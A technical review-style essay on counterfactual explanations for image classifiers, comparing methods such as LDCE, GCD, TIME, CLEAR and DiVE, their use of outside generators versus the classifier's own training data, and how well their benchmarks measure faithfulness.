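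But the filter removes whatever the generator doesn't vary, whether that is noise or a shortcut the classifier uses. Dombrowski and colleagues' proof for GANs and autoencoders assumes that the generator can produce all of the data, and there is no particular reason to believe that an outside generator can. Their preferred generator, a normalising flow, is a network that can be run exactly backwards, so it loses no information even on unfamiliar images.

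Even that doesn't guarantee a faithful counterfactual, because a feature can shrink without vanishing. If J stretches a direction by some factor, J Jᵀ multiplies the gradient in that direction by the factor's square. Suppose a generator varies make-up only a tenth as much as it varies smiles. The filtered gradient is then (2, 0.01, 0). The classifier's own gradient is only twice as large for smiles as for make-up, but the counterfactual changes the smile 200 times as much, so nobody would see the change in make-up.

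The formula is local, and J changes from one code to another. A long search can also reach regions where the generator had little training data. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) built a curved surface of data points with a hole in the middle, and found that ordinary latent search went straight through the hole. There the generator extrapolates beyond its training data, so not every image it can make is realistic. Their remedy penalizes steps wherever the generator's output is uncertain, which keeps the search near the data. It also makes it harder to find out what the classifier does elsewhere, which is a loss only if the explanation is supposed to cover images there.

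### Which images should the explanation cover?

*CounterFlow* (2026) requires counterfactuals to have a minimum density under the true data distribution, as Vaeth and colleagues do. This requirement is common, but "the true data distribution" can be ambiguous. A classifier trained in one hospital and used in another has at least two data distributions, and someone worried about strange inputs may care about neither.

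The case for staying near the training data comes partly from work on Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among the input's features. Computing them usually involves replacing some features while keeping others, which can produce inputs unlike any real data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argued against relying on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to predict "dog" when a picture contains many random black pixels. An explanation computed by blacking out pixels in a photograph of a dog would then partly reflect this quirk, which is unrelated to why the classifier labelled the original photograph "dog".

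Unrealistic inputs also create a security problem. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack on models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. The attackers changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The Shapley value for race then fell to zero, even though the models still used only race on real people.

In the paper that introduced TIME, Jeanneret and colleagues raise a related objection to how some researchers use text-to-image models to produce unusual pictures and find where a classifier fails. They consider it normal for a classifier to misclassify a dog wearing glasses, since nobody trained it on dogs with glasses. In their view, such failures show how datasets are biased under a change of distribution, not what the model learned.

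This objection is too strong as a general rule. The classifier does produce an output for the dog with glasses, and the output will be the same if such a dog appears in use.

Odd images can also show how a classifier treats ordinary ones. When Bender and colleagues studied a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, one of their edits often produced an empty railway track, which the classifier labeled a freight car. Neither label fits, but the image exposed a shortcut that nobody had reported. Retraining on such counterfactuals raised average accuracy across groups of real test images from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain rests on very few errors, since the original classifier had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks.

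Staying strictly within the training data can make it impossible to tell which features a classifier uses. Suppose smiling (s) and make-up (c) always occur together in the training photographs, so that s = c. Classifiers with the logits 2s + c − 2, 3s − 2 and 3c − 2 then agree on every training image, although the second does not use make-up and the third does not use smiling. Only a face with one feature but not the other can distinguish them. A generator trained on the same photographs may never produce such a face, but one trained on other data might.

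Covering all possible inputs would allow the adversarial changes again. For someone looking for shortcuts, the sensible range is the images the classifier could be given in use, including combinations of features that were rare or absent in training. An outside generator helps if it covers more of that range than the training data did, and hurts if it covers less.

### An explainer that never consults the classifier

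*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026), by contrast, leaves the classifier out. Its method starts from two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder turns each scan into a latent code, and another network splits the code into a part common to both sets and a part specific to one. Two further networks enforce the split during training. One predicts from the common part which set a scan came from, the other predicts the specific part from the common part, and the splitting network is trained to make both predictions fail. To make a counterfactual, the method swaps the specific parts of two scans and keeps the common ones.

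He and Gori trained a classifier separately and used it only to score the results. Adding a tumour flipped its decision 95.3% of the time, and removing one flipped it 91.4% of the time. The rates for DiME, which follows the classifier's gradient throughout, were 94.7% and 74.1%.

He and Gori's method achieves these excellent flip rates without using the classifier to make its pictures. It would return exactly the same pictures for any other classifier of the same scans, so they can't show how one classifier differs from another. These results are the clearest evidence that a method can have a high flip rate and produce realistic images without being faithful to the classifier.

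The method can explain how the two sets of images differ, which may be just what a doctor or a student wants. It could also suggest possible shortcuts, because a scanner mark that appears only on tumour scans would belong to the specific part. Both uses need care, because a simple classifier could still guess the set from the common part 58% of the time, where a clean split would give 50%. He and Gori also acknowledge that the data alone don't determine a unique correct split (the method is not "identifiable") and that the method can't discover causes.

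They present independence from the classifier as an advantage, since an explainer that follows a classifier can pick up its shortcuts. But an auditor needs to find those shortcuts. If a classifier read only the scanner mark, swapping the specific parts would still flip its decision, but anyone comparing the two scans would see a tumour appear and could wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on it.

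## How does an explainer built on outside data find a counterfactual?

Unlike He and Gori's method, an explainer of one particular classifier has to use something from that classifier to produce the picture. The table shows how four explainers do this and what else influences the result.

| Explainer | What the target classifier supplies | What else shapes the change | What draws the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
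| LDCE | A gradient at every denoising step | The generator's response to the name of the class | Stable Diffusion or an ImageNet diffusion model |
| GCD | Scores for many variations of one picture, then for each candidate | A measure of visual similarity | A diffusion autoencoder |
| Alipour and colleagues | Labels for finished pictures | A network that recognises named attributes | A GAN |
| TIME | Labels for the training images, then for finished pictures | Tokens learned from those images | Stable Diffusion |

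### Filtering the classifier's gradient

Like DiME, LDCE uses a diffusion model to redraw a noised photograph while the classifier's gradient steers the process. Suppose LDCE-txt, the version that uses Stable Diffusion, has to turn an unsmiling face into one that the classifier labels "smile". Stable Diffusion's encoder first compresses the photograph x into a latent code. The explainer then adds noise to this code up to a starting step T, using the same noising formula as in diffusion model training but with the latent code in place of the image.

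Farid and colleagues start at step 200 for faces and step 250 for flowers, presumably because changing an orchid into a rose requires a bigger change than making a face smile. The noise is random, so each draw gives a different counterfactual, and they recommend generating several.

At each step t, the denoising network estimates the noise in z_t twice. The estimate ε_0 comes from an empty prompt, and ε_c comes from a prompt that names the target class c, here "a photo of a smiling person". The explainer uses the unprompted estimate to predict the clean picture:

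x̂ = D((z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_0) / √α_t)

This solves the noising formula for the clean code, then applies the decoder D, which turns codes into pixels. None of the steps so far use the target classifier.

Now the classifier f scores x̂, and the explainer computes two gradients with respect to z_t. One is for the classification loss L and the other is for the distance d from the original photograph, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels:

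g = √(1 − α_t) · ∇L(f(x̂), c)

h = √(1 − α_t) · ∇d(x̂, x)

The gradient g may still contain adversarial changes. To remove them, LDCE compares g with the difference ε_c − ε_0, which works as a classifier even though nobody trained the generator to be one. By Bayes' rule, p(c | z) = p(z | c) · p(c) / p(z). If we take logarithms and then gradients with respect to z, p(c) drops out because it doesn't depend on z:

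∇ log p(c | z) = ∇ log p(z | c) − ∇ log p(z)

A trained denoiser's noise estimate is approximately −√(1 − α_t) times the gradient of the log density of noisy codes. The prompted estimate therefore gives the first term on the right and the unprompted estimate gives the second:

ε_c − ε_0 ≈ −√(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(c | z_t)

This is the generator's implicit classifier. If L is the cross-entropy loss (the negative log of the probability f gives to c), then g has the same form, with the target classifier's probability in place of the generator's. So g and ε_c − ε_0 estimate the same kind of quantity, but g comes from a classifier trained on celebrity faces, while ε_c − ε_0 comes from a generator trained on web data.

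LDCE compares them patch by patch. If θ_i is the angle between the two vectors in patch i, the filtered gradient k is:

k_i = g_i if θ_i ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise

For LDCE-txt, Farid and colleagues set the threshold γ to 45° for flowers and pets, 50° for ImageNet and 55° for faces. A patch is a single position in the latent code, which in Stable Diffusion holds four numbers representing a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Say g is (3, 1, 0, 0) in some patch. If the generator's direction there is (1, 1, 0, 0), the angle is 27° and g stays unchanged. If the generator's direction is (0, 1, 0, 0), the angle is 72° and all of g in that patch becomes zero, including the component that the two directions share.

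The patches need to be small, because two vectors with very many entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. DVCE compares the target classifier's gradient with a robust classifier's over the whole image, and Farid and colleagues found that about 98% of these pairs were more than 60° apart. With only four numbers, the angle varies much more, so some patches will pass by chance. If the two directions were unrelated, about 9% of patches would pass at 45° and about 16% at 55°.

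Finally, the explainer adds what is left of the gradient to the unprompted noise estimate:

ε̂ = ε_0 + η · (λ_c · k/‖k‖ + λ_d · h/‖h‖) · ‖ε_c‖

The weights λ_c and λ_d balance changing the decision against staying close to the original, and η (set to 2) scales both. A standard sampler then subtracts a little of the noise ε̂ and moves to step t − 1. Because the sampler subtracts this noise, adding the gradient of a loss to ε̂ lowers that loss. After the last step, D decodes the counterfactual.

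The prompt affects only which patches of g are kept and, through ‖ε_c‖, how strong the push is. It doesn't add a smile itself, so in principle everything specific to the class comes from the target classifier.

Dividing by ‖k‖ gives the filtered gradient the same total length whether 5% or 90% of the patches passed the filter. The filter therefore concentrates the gradient in the patches that pass instead of weakening it. The finished picture doesn't show how much the filter removed, which matters if the removed part was a shortcut.

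LDCE-txt also needs a target class whose name Stable Diffusion can interpret. "Rose" works, but a factory's "defect type 7" probably wouldn't. If there are more than two classes, someone also has to choose the target. For ImageNet, Farid and colleagues pick at random from the four nearest classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For pets and flowers, they pick from the five classes that a separate image network rates as most similar to the photograph.

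### Learning from scores alone

GCD works without the classifier's gradient. Its generator, a diffusion autoencoder, represents a picture with two codes. An encoder produces a semantic code z of 512 numbers, which holds attributes such as age and expression. A noise code as large as the picture holds details such as earrings and individual strands of hair. GCD changes only the semantic code.

Sobieski and Biecek start with one source picture x, add a random offset to its semantic code, and use the generator to produce the resulting picture x̃. They then record two numbers. The first is the classifier's score f(x̃), set to be positive for the current decision and negative for the other. The second is s(x, x̃), a distance computed from an image network's features that roughly matches how different two pictures look to people. GCD's proxy, a small copy of the classifier, learns to predict both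 numbers from the code.

In the tests, results stopped improving after roughly 8,000 variations for most settings, and they were already close to that level after the first 1,000. Each variation takes 250 passes through the denoising network, so 8,000 variations take about two million passes.

The proxy is an ordinary network that the explainer owns, so its gradient is available even when the classifier's isn't. If p_f and p_s are its two predictions, the gradient at the source picture's code is:

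d = ∇_z (p_f(z) + λ · p_s(z))

Moving a code against d should lower the score without changing the picture's appearance too much. The balance depends on λ. With λ at 2 or 4, the search stayed so close to the original that the decision didn't flip, and Sobieski and Biecek settled on 1.

To explain another picture, GCD encodes it and moves its code in the same direction. It tries 128 step lengths and keeps the picture with the lowest value of f(x̃) + λ · s(x, x̃). This time the score comes from the target classifier instead of the proxy, so each explanation takes 128 queries. Explaining 1,000 faces takes 128,000 queries, far more than training the proxy did, which would be a noticeable expense for an auditor who pays per query.

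Surprisingly, a direction found on one face works on nearly all the others. The generator may be part of the reason, because diffusion autoencoders are known to have directions that add a feature, such as a moustache, to any face. The direction found with the proxy may simply be the generator's own direction for "age", and could then flip the predictions of many different age classifiers.

The same direction can visibly change different faces in different ways. A single age direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman but mostly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because moustaches are more common on older faces. Directions taken from different source pictures also changed the same face's eyes, chin and skin differently, although they flipped about the same share of decisions. The explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of source picture.

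One direction gives only one counterfactual per picture. To get more, Sobieski and Biecek compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the same expression. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the expression curves along its eigenvector. They use the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. These usually flip fewer decisions than the gradient direction, though for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) the best one flipped 99% of decisions, compared with 78% for the gradient direction.

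GCD needs so little from its generator that Sobieski and Biecek could use a diffusion autoencoder trained only on CelebA faces to explain an ImageNet classifier. They flipped about 90% of the classifier's decisions, for example by turning banjos into acoustic guitars, and concluded that the method works even when the generator's training data doesn't represent the test pictures. But it is hard to see how a 512-number code learned from faces could describe a guitar, so this may be better evidence that GCD can flip decisions than that it can explain them.

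Scores are a weak guide compared with gradients, and GCD's pictures can include irrelevant changes, such as a slightly altered hair clip in one smile example. Sobieski and Biecek try to pick out the changes that mattered with a heatmap. They generate a series of m pictures leading from the original to a counterfactual, and for each pixel i they add up the following ratio over the whole series:

(f(x^(k+1)) − f(x^k)) / (x_i^(k+1) − x_i^k)

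They then multiply the sum by the pixel's total change and divide by m − 1. In the smile example, the heatmap highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose and ignores the hair clip. But the numerator is the same for every pixel, because the classifier gives one score for the whole picture. If a pixel changes by the same amount at each step, its result equals the full change in the score, whether it lies in the teeth or the hair clip. The heatmap therefore depends on how evenly each pixel changed and at which steps, and is poor evidence of which pixels the classifier used.

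### Changing one named attribute

With LDCE and GCD, the viewer has to work out what changed. Alipour and colleagues start from a list of attributes and measure how much each one affects an attractiveness classifier's output.

Their generator G is StyleGAN2, a GAN that draws realistic, high-resolution pictures. They add a small network M, the shift predictor, which takes a latent code z and a list of requested attributes and returns a new code ẑ. To train it, they draw a random code, choose the requested attributes by coin flip, and let G draw the picture for ẑ. The attribute network then labels the picture, and training minimises:

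L_a + γ · ‖ẑ − z‖

The term L_a measures how far the labels are from the request, and the second term keeps the new code close to the old one. This stage uses neither photographs nor the target classifier, which labels the original and changed pictures only afterwards.

From those labels, Alipour and colleagues compute two probabilities. For heavy make-up they are:

necessity = P("not attractive" after removing make-up | make-up, "attractive")

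sufficiency = P("attractive" after adding make-up | no make-up, "not attractive")

Suppose a classifier labels 60 faces with heavy make-up "attractive", and removing the make-up changes the label for 15 of them. The necessity of make-up is then 15/60, or 0.25. This score describes the classifier's behaviour across a group of faces, unlike a single counterfactual. In the experiment, making faces younger or adding make-up was most likely to turn "not attractive" into "attractive", while adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to do the reverse.

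Alipour and colleagues also tested the scores on a model whose workings they knew, a logistic regression that predicts attractiveness from the attributes alone. The scores broadly matched its coefficients. For example, youth and make-up had large positive coefficients and high sufficiency. The test is a useful check on how the scores are calculated, but a weak check on whether the images show the intended changes, because the regression's attributes came from the same network that had trained the shift predictor. If that network labelled smooth skin as make-up, the test wouldn't reveal the error.

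A bigger problem is that the shift predictor often changes other attributes along with the requested one, while the calculation assumes that the attributes are independent. Some of the effect credited to make-up may therefore come from youth. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate these effects well. It also can't find shortcuts that aren't on the list.

### Turning classes into prompts

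TIME puts the classifier's classes into Stable Diffusion's vocabulary. Its tokens come from textual inversion, a technique that adjusts only the list of numbers e behind a new word in the prompt:

minimise over e:  the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, C)‖²

Here C is a prompt containing the new word, and ε_θ is the generator's estimate of the noise ε added to a training picture. This is the ordinary training objective of a diffusion model, except that only the new word can change. If the estimate improves, the word must encode something about the pictures.

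Jeanneret and colleagues learn the context token from all the training images, using a prompt of the form "A [context] picture". To learn the class tokens, they group the same images by the target classifier's predictions and use the prompt "A [context] image with a [class]".

To explain a photograph that the classifier labels "no smile", TIME adds noise in a way that it can exactly undo, using the prompt for "no smile". It stops partway, usually after 25 to 35 of 50 steps, so that the layout of the face survives. Then it removes the noise again with the prompts swapped:

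ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, t, C_smile) − w · ε_θ(z_t, t, C_no smile)

The first term pulls the picture towards the target class, and the second pushes it away from the original one. Jeanneret and colleagues added the second term because many pictures hardly changed without it. If the classifier still labels the picture "no smile", TIME tries again with more noise or a larger w. At this stage, TIME uses the classifier only to check finished pictures.

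Almost all of TIME's information about the classifier comes from one label per training image. If the classifier is accurate, its labels divide the images into nearly the same groups as the true labels would, and the tokens capture whatever distinguishes those groups. If people who smile in the photographs also tend to wear make-up, the "smile" token can pick up make-up whether or not the classifier uses it. Two classifiers that label the training images identically would lead to identical tokens, even if one relied on lips and the other on cheeks.

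An auditor could also follow this procedure without the classifier's training images, by collecting other faces, having the classifier label them, and learning both kinds of token from those. This might reveal more if the new collection included combinations that were rare in training, such as make-up without a smile. Jeanneret and colleagues used the original training set, so their results don't show how well this would work.

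A class token is an imprecise way to edit complicated scenes. When a classifier had to decide from a street photograph whether a car should stop or move, TIME changed most of the picture. Some of the changes were still informative, such as removing red lights and adding motion blur to turn "stop" into "move".

### What newer explainers changed

More explainers have since used general-purpose generators. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image diffusion model to find the attributes that affect a classifier, whereas *Explaining in Style* used a purpose-built GAN. Explainers from 2025 and 2026 mostly change how the classifier's gradient reaches the generator.

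One change is to use the classifier to choose where to edit the image. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) compute a heatmap of the regions that support the original label and set the gradient to zero everywhere else. Their explainer, ECED, then alternates between changing the latent code along the remaining gradient and cleaning up the result with a few steps of Stable Diffusion. They prove that the trimmed gradient always stays within 90° of the full one, so a small enough step still lowers the loss. This is because the inner product of the two vectors equals the squared length of the trimmed gradient, which is positive unless the trimmed gradient is zero. The same argument applies to LDCE's filter, which also only sets patches to zero.

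ECED gives the generator more influence than LDCE does, because it redraws the marked region with a prompt that names the target class. When ECED turns an Egyptian cat into a Persian one, the long fur can come from Stable Diffusion itself. For faces, Luu and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator for the task, so in that case it is no longer purely general. Preserving the background also takes time, because ECED adjusts the decoder separately for every picture. One counterfactual takes about 150 seconds.

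Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, object that LDCE's filter keeps or drops each patch whole and compares the gradient with another classifier, when the real conflict is with the direction in which the generator is moving. Their generator is a flow matching model, which supplies that direction explicitly as a velocity v. If u is the direction that most reduces the classification loss, CLEAR splits it into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to v:

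u_par = (u · v / ‖v‖²) · v  and  u_perp = u − u_par

Where u and v conflict, it shrinks only the parallel part:

û = u_perp + (1 − β) · u_par

The factor β is −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 3). The cosine is −0.32, so β is 0.63 and û is (−0.37, 3). This removes most of the conflict with v and leaves the second component at 3. If u = (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.71, so β is capped at 1 and û is (0, 1).

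CLEAR needs no prompt, so it would also work for a class without a name. It caps the push at the length of v but, unlike LDCE, doesn't stretch a small gradient up to a fixed length, so the push can fade as the classifier's confidence in the new class rises.

Like ECED, CLEAR limits the edit with a heatmap, which it recomputes at every step. For smiles, it keeps the top 5% of pixels, takes the largest connected region and adds a small margin. At the end, it restores the original pixels outside that region. This prevents stray changes to distant details such as a hair clip, but if a classifier relied on both the mouth and the hairline, the finished picture could show only one of them. CLEAR has not yet been tested with outside data, because Zeng and colleagues used generators trained on CelebA-HQ and ImageNet to explain classifiers of the same two datasets.

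*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) takes LDCE-txt's approach further. It uses large pretrained generators without any fine-tuning, either diffusion models or rectified flows (a kind of flow matching that moves from noise to image along nearly straight paths). These generators already handle large images, so the explainer can work at up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, sixteen times as many as LDCE's 256 × 256. Zeid and Bender tested it on medical and everyday images.

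One method avoids adversarial changes by having the explainer follow the gradient of a surrogate instead of the target classifier's. The surrogate is a second classifier trained to imitate the target but with a smoother output. Its training includes blends of two images, softened labels and adversarial examples, all of which discourage sudden jumps in the output. This removes the generator's implicit classifier from the process, but the counterfactual then depends on how well the surrogate copies the target, including the target's shortcuts. The surrogate also needs labelled images. If those come from the target's training data, the explainer as a whole has used that data even though its generator was not trained on it.

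To find a second explanation, SCE-LITE-HQ marks the regions that the first counterfactual changed and restricts the next search to other regions. If the first counterfactual changes the mouth, the second can't simply change it again, so a shortcut in another part of the face is more likely to appear.

Unlike recent methods that rely on ready-made general generators, *CounterFlow* trains a new flow for each classifier. It sorts images by the classifier's predictions, much as TIME does, and matches each image in one group with a similar image in the other. The flow learns to turn the first image into the second, and an extra loss term rewards results that the classifier gives the new label. Once trained, the flow can explain an image in a single run, without gradients or search, but training it requires a suitable set of images.

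## Do explainers trained on the classifier's own data do better?

Explainers whose generators were trained on the classifier's own data do slightly better on the standard scores in some comparisons and slightly worse in others. They have a large advantage only on street scenes. But every comparison also changes something besides the generator's training data, and the standard scores don't measure faithfulness. One experiment with a deliberately biased classifier suggests that both kinds of explainer miss much of the bias.

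### One explainer with two generators

Farid and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They used LDCE with two generators to explain the same ImageNet classifier on a sample of 10,000 photographs.

| | LDCE-cls | LDCE-txt |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's training data | ImageNet | Web-scale |
| Flip rate | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| FID (lower is better) | 14.03 | 21.0 |
| sFID (lower is better) | 19.25 | 26.5 |
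| Total pixel change | 12,375 | 11,577 |

The outside generator flipped slightly more decisions with slightly smaller changes, but its pictures scored worse for realism. That gap in realism arises partly because FID, the score used, compares the counterfactuals with ImageNet photographs, and LDCE-cls's generator learned specifically what those look like, including how they are framed and lit. Pictures from another generator could look real and still score worse because they resemble a different collection.

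Farid and colleagues also tested three pairs of similar classes, this time alongside ACE, an explainer trained on the classifier's own data. ACE runs an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, which removes noise-like changes, and then restores most of the original pixels. The table shows the version of ACE that flipped more of the classifier's decisions.

| Classes | Flip rate: ACE | LDCE-cls | LDCE-txt | COUT: ACE | LDCE-cls | LDCE-txt |
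|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 81% | 88% | 81% | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 95% | 100% | 98% | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 97% | 99% | 99% | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The ImageNet generator helps LDCE with zebras and cheetahs but makes little difference for cats. ACE also has an ImageNet generator but never beats LDCE-txt on either score. The search procedure seems to matter at least as much as the generator's training data.

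The two versions of LDCE differ in other ways too. One generator takes a class label and the other takes a text prompt. They are different networks, and Stable Diffusion learned from far more pictures. Farid and colleagues also tuned the settings separately, so the weight on changing the decision was 2.3 for LDCE-cls and 3.95 for LDCE-txt, while the weight on staying close to the original was 0.3 and 1.2. Those weights alone could easily explain a difference of 1.3 percentage points in the flip rate. (Without its gradient filter, LDCE flipped 98.4% of decisions, so a single design choice can matter far more than that.)

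### Faces, X-rays and street scenes

Farid and colleagues, Jeanneret and colleagues, and Sobieski and Biecek all explained the same public classifier of smiles and age on CelebA-HQ. The table combines their results, with the smile score before the age score.

| Explainer | Generator's training data | Flip rate | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Own | 97.0%, 97.0% | 18.1, 18.7 | 0.65, 0.56 |
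| ACE | Own | 95.0%, 95.0% | 3.2, 5.3 | 0.55, 0.40 |
| ACE without restored pixels | Own | 95.7%, 98.7% | 26.1, 24.6 | 0.47, 0.46 |
| TIME | Web-scale, plus tokens from own data | 97.1%, 89.9% | 11.0, 20.9 | 0.63, 0.31 |
| LDCE-txt | Web-scale | Not reported | 13.6, 14.2 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| GCD | FFHQ | 97.5%, 96.0% | 7.3, 9.5 | 0.51, 0.30 |

ACE, whose generator was trained on the classifier's own data, has the best FID by a wide margin, but that lead depends on a step that restores original pixels. When Jeanneret and colleagues left out this step and kept the same generator and training data, ACE's FID for smiles rose from 3.2 to 26.1, worse than every outside generator in the table.

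COUT scores are stronger evidence for generators trained on the classifier's own data, since DiME and ACE score highest for age. But these two also follow the classifier's gradient more fully than the others, since LDCE discards part of it and TIME and GCD don't use it. For smiles, TIME scores nearly twice as high as LDCE-txt, even though both use Stable Diffusion. TIME's tokens come from the classifier's training images, so its higher score might be due to that data or just to its different way of editing.

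Sobieski and Biecek also ran GCD on the original CelebA, using a generator they trained on CelebA. It flipped 97.2% of smile decisions and 96.0% of age decisions, almost the same as with the FFHQ generator on CelebA-HQ. They repeated both experiments with five source pictures each. The average flip rates for smile and age were 95.8% and 96.4% with the FFHQ generator, and 95.4% and 95.1% with the CelebA generator. Changing the source picture moved these rates by about one point, so the differences are too small to clearly favor either generator.

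This comparison changes several things at once, because CelebA-HQ has larger images and a different classifier. Flip rates are also a poor test of whether a generator suits the data. GCD flipped about 90% of an ImageNet classifier's decisions with a generator trained on faces, but between 75% (lung lesions) and 91% (lung opacity) of an X-ray classifier's decisions with a generator trained on matching X-rays.

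The type of generator can matter much more than these differences. When Sobieski and Biecek replaced GCD's diffusion autoencoder on CelebA-HQ, the flip rate for age fell from 96% to 76% with a GAN and to 71% with an older kind of autoencoder. DiVE's generator was trained on the classifier's own data for both face datasets. A face-recognition network matched 97.3% of its counterfactuals to the original person on CelebA but only 35.7% on CelebA-HQ, because DiVE's autoencoder couldn't generate the larger face images well.

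Generators trained on the classifier's own data have a large lead on street scenes. For the classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move, ACE flipped 99.9% of decisions, DiME 90.5% and TIME 81.8%. TIME's lower rate is more likely due to its imprecise class token, since it has no gradient to indicate which traffic light matters. Unfamiliar content is probably not the main problem, because Stable Diffusion was surely trained on many street images.

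Most of these results date from 2021 to 2024, and general-purpose generators have improved since. Zeid and Bender report that SCE-LITE-HQ matches or beats explainers with dataset-specific generators, which shows that a general-purpose generator can now be good enough. But SCE-LITE-HQ also differs from those explainers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what training the same generator on the classifier's images would have added.

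### What the training images add to TIME

TIME allows a narrower comparison, in which the generator stays the same and only the prompt changes. When a generic description replaced the context tokens learned from the classifier's training images, the flip rate fell from 92.9% to 73.9%, so the training images appear very useful.

But the tokens also made the edits stronger. At 35 noise steps, the average similarity between the original and changed faces, measured by a face-recognition network, was 0.67 with the tokens and 0.75 without. It is fairer to compare runs with about the same flip rate. With the tokens and 30 steps, TIME flipped 74.0% of decisions, nearly the same as without the tokens at 35 steps, and the similarity was 0.77. So for about the same flip rate, the tokens preserved the face only slightly better, and they made the correlation difference slightly worse (2.66 against 2.41).

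This test also leaves most of TIME's dependence on the training data in place, because the class tokens came from the training images in both runs.

### Letters the autoencoder never saw

Rodríguez and colleagues designed DiVE to find what they call non-trivial explanations. If a smile classifier outputs "no smile", adding a smile is a trivial explanation, because everybody expects that to change the output. Changing the output by editing the hair and leaving the mouth alone would reveal something new.

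DiVE encodes the picture x as a list z of 128 numbers and looks for several changes to it, δ_1 to δ_n. If D is the decoder, each change gives a candidate x_i = D(z + δ_i), and DiVE minimises:

Σ L(f(x_i), y′) + λ · Σ (‖x − x_i‖ + γ · ‖δ_i‖) + α · R

The first sum is small when the classifier gives the wanted answer, and the second is small when each picture and its code stay close to the original, with both distances measured as sums of absolute differences. R grows when two of the changes point the same way in the latent space, so minimising it makes the explanations differ.

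To avoid trivial explanations, DiVE calculates how strongly the classifier responds to each number in the code. It uses the Fisher information matrix:

F = average of ∇_z ln p(y | z) · (∇_z ln p(y | z))ᵀ

Each entry on the diagonal is the classifier's average squared response to one latent number. The largest entries usually correspond to the smile itself, so DiVE can hold those numbers fixed and search among the rest. The best version of DiVE also uses the off-diagonal entries to group numbers that affect the classifier together, and each counterfactual can change only one group.

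Rodríguez and colleagues count a counterfactual as successful if it changes the target classifier's prediction but not that of an oracle, a separate network whose predictions are treated as the truth. This measure rewards explanations that expose the classifier's mistakes, but adversarial changes would also count as successes. The oracle is also not a very good substitute for human judges. For an age classifier, the best version of DiVE had a success rate of 51% according to the oracle, against 19% for xGEM+, a simpler explainer with a similar autoencoder. When Rodríguez and colleagues asked 20 people to judge a different set of pictures, the rates were 42% and 38%.

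Their test with letters used images drawn by a program called Synbols. The autoencoder learned from 32 characters and the classifier from 16 others. To plant the shortcut, they sorted the fonts into 16 groups by appearance and gave each of the classifier's 16 characters its own group. For example, h came mostly in heavy display fonts and í in very thin ones. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise í partly by its thin strokes, and a good counterfactual might make the classifier label an h as í just by thinning it.

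With this autoencoder, all of DiVE's versions beat xGEM+, and they ranked in the same order as when the autoencoder had learned from the same distribution as the classifier. This is unusually close to a controlled comparison, because the images, the explainer and the kind of autoencoder stay the same while the characters used to train the autoencoder change.

It is still an easy test for an outside generator. The 32 training characters include ë and ö, so the autoencoder had already learned to draw the two dots of ï. Rodríguez and colleagues knew which fonts went with which character, but they didn't score whether the counterfactuals moved towards the right fonts. A distortion that changed the classifier's prediction but not the oracle's counted as much as a change that revealed the shortcut.

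### A classifier with a known bias

The bias test on CelebA gets closer to measuring faithfulness. It uses the smile classifier trained on the biased version of CelebA, in which the men smile and the women don't, and a second trained on data without this link. DiVE's autoencoder never saw the biased version. Rodríguez and colleagues compared DiVE with xGEM+ and with Progressive Exaggeration, whose GAN learns from the same data as the classifier it explains.

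For each counterfactual that flipped the decision, the oracle checked whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It should change often if the classifier relies on gender and almost never if it doesn't.

| Classifier | Wanted label | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | "Ground truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smile | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased | No smile | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
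| Unbiased | Smile | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased | No smile | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

By this measure, all the explainers greatly understated the bias. DiVE changed gender in 22% of the counterfactuals that added a smile and 36% of those that removed one, while the "true" values were 75% and 67%. Some of those changes aren't evidence of the bias, since DiVE also changed gender in 10% and 7% of cases for the unbiased classifier. Someone who looked at a few of DiVE's pictures could easily conclude that gender mattered little to the biased classifier.

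However, the "ground truth" is a questionable measure because it is the gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, not the share of counterfactuals that should change gender. The two agree at the extremes. If the classifier used only gender, it would recognise every smiling man and miss every smiling woman, so the gap would be 1 and every faithful counterfactual would have to change gender. If it treated men and women identically, both numbers could be 0. In between, a classifier might use gender heavily and still change its answer when only the mouth changes, so the true shortfall could be smaller than the table suggests.

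The way the test selects pictures may also hide some of the bias. The oracle classified 89% of DiVE's counterfactuals with an added smile as male. If only 22% had changed gender, at least 67% must have started out male. That is odd, because a classifier that links smiling with men should give the label "no smile" mostly to women. One possible reason is that the test counts only successful flips. If DiVE often failed on women, whose faces would have needed the bigger change, the results would exclude the cases where gender mattered most.

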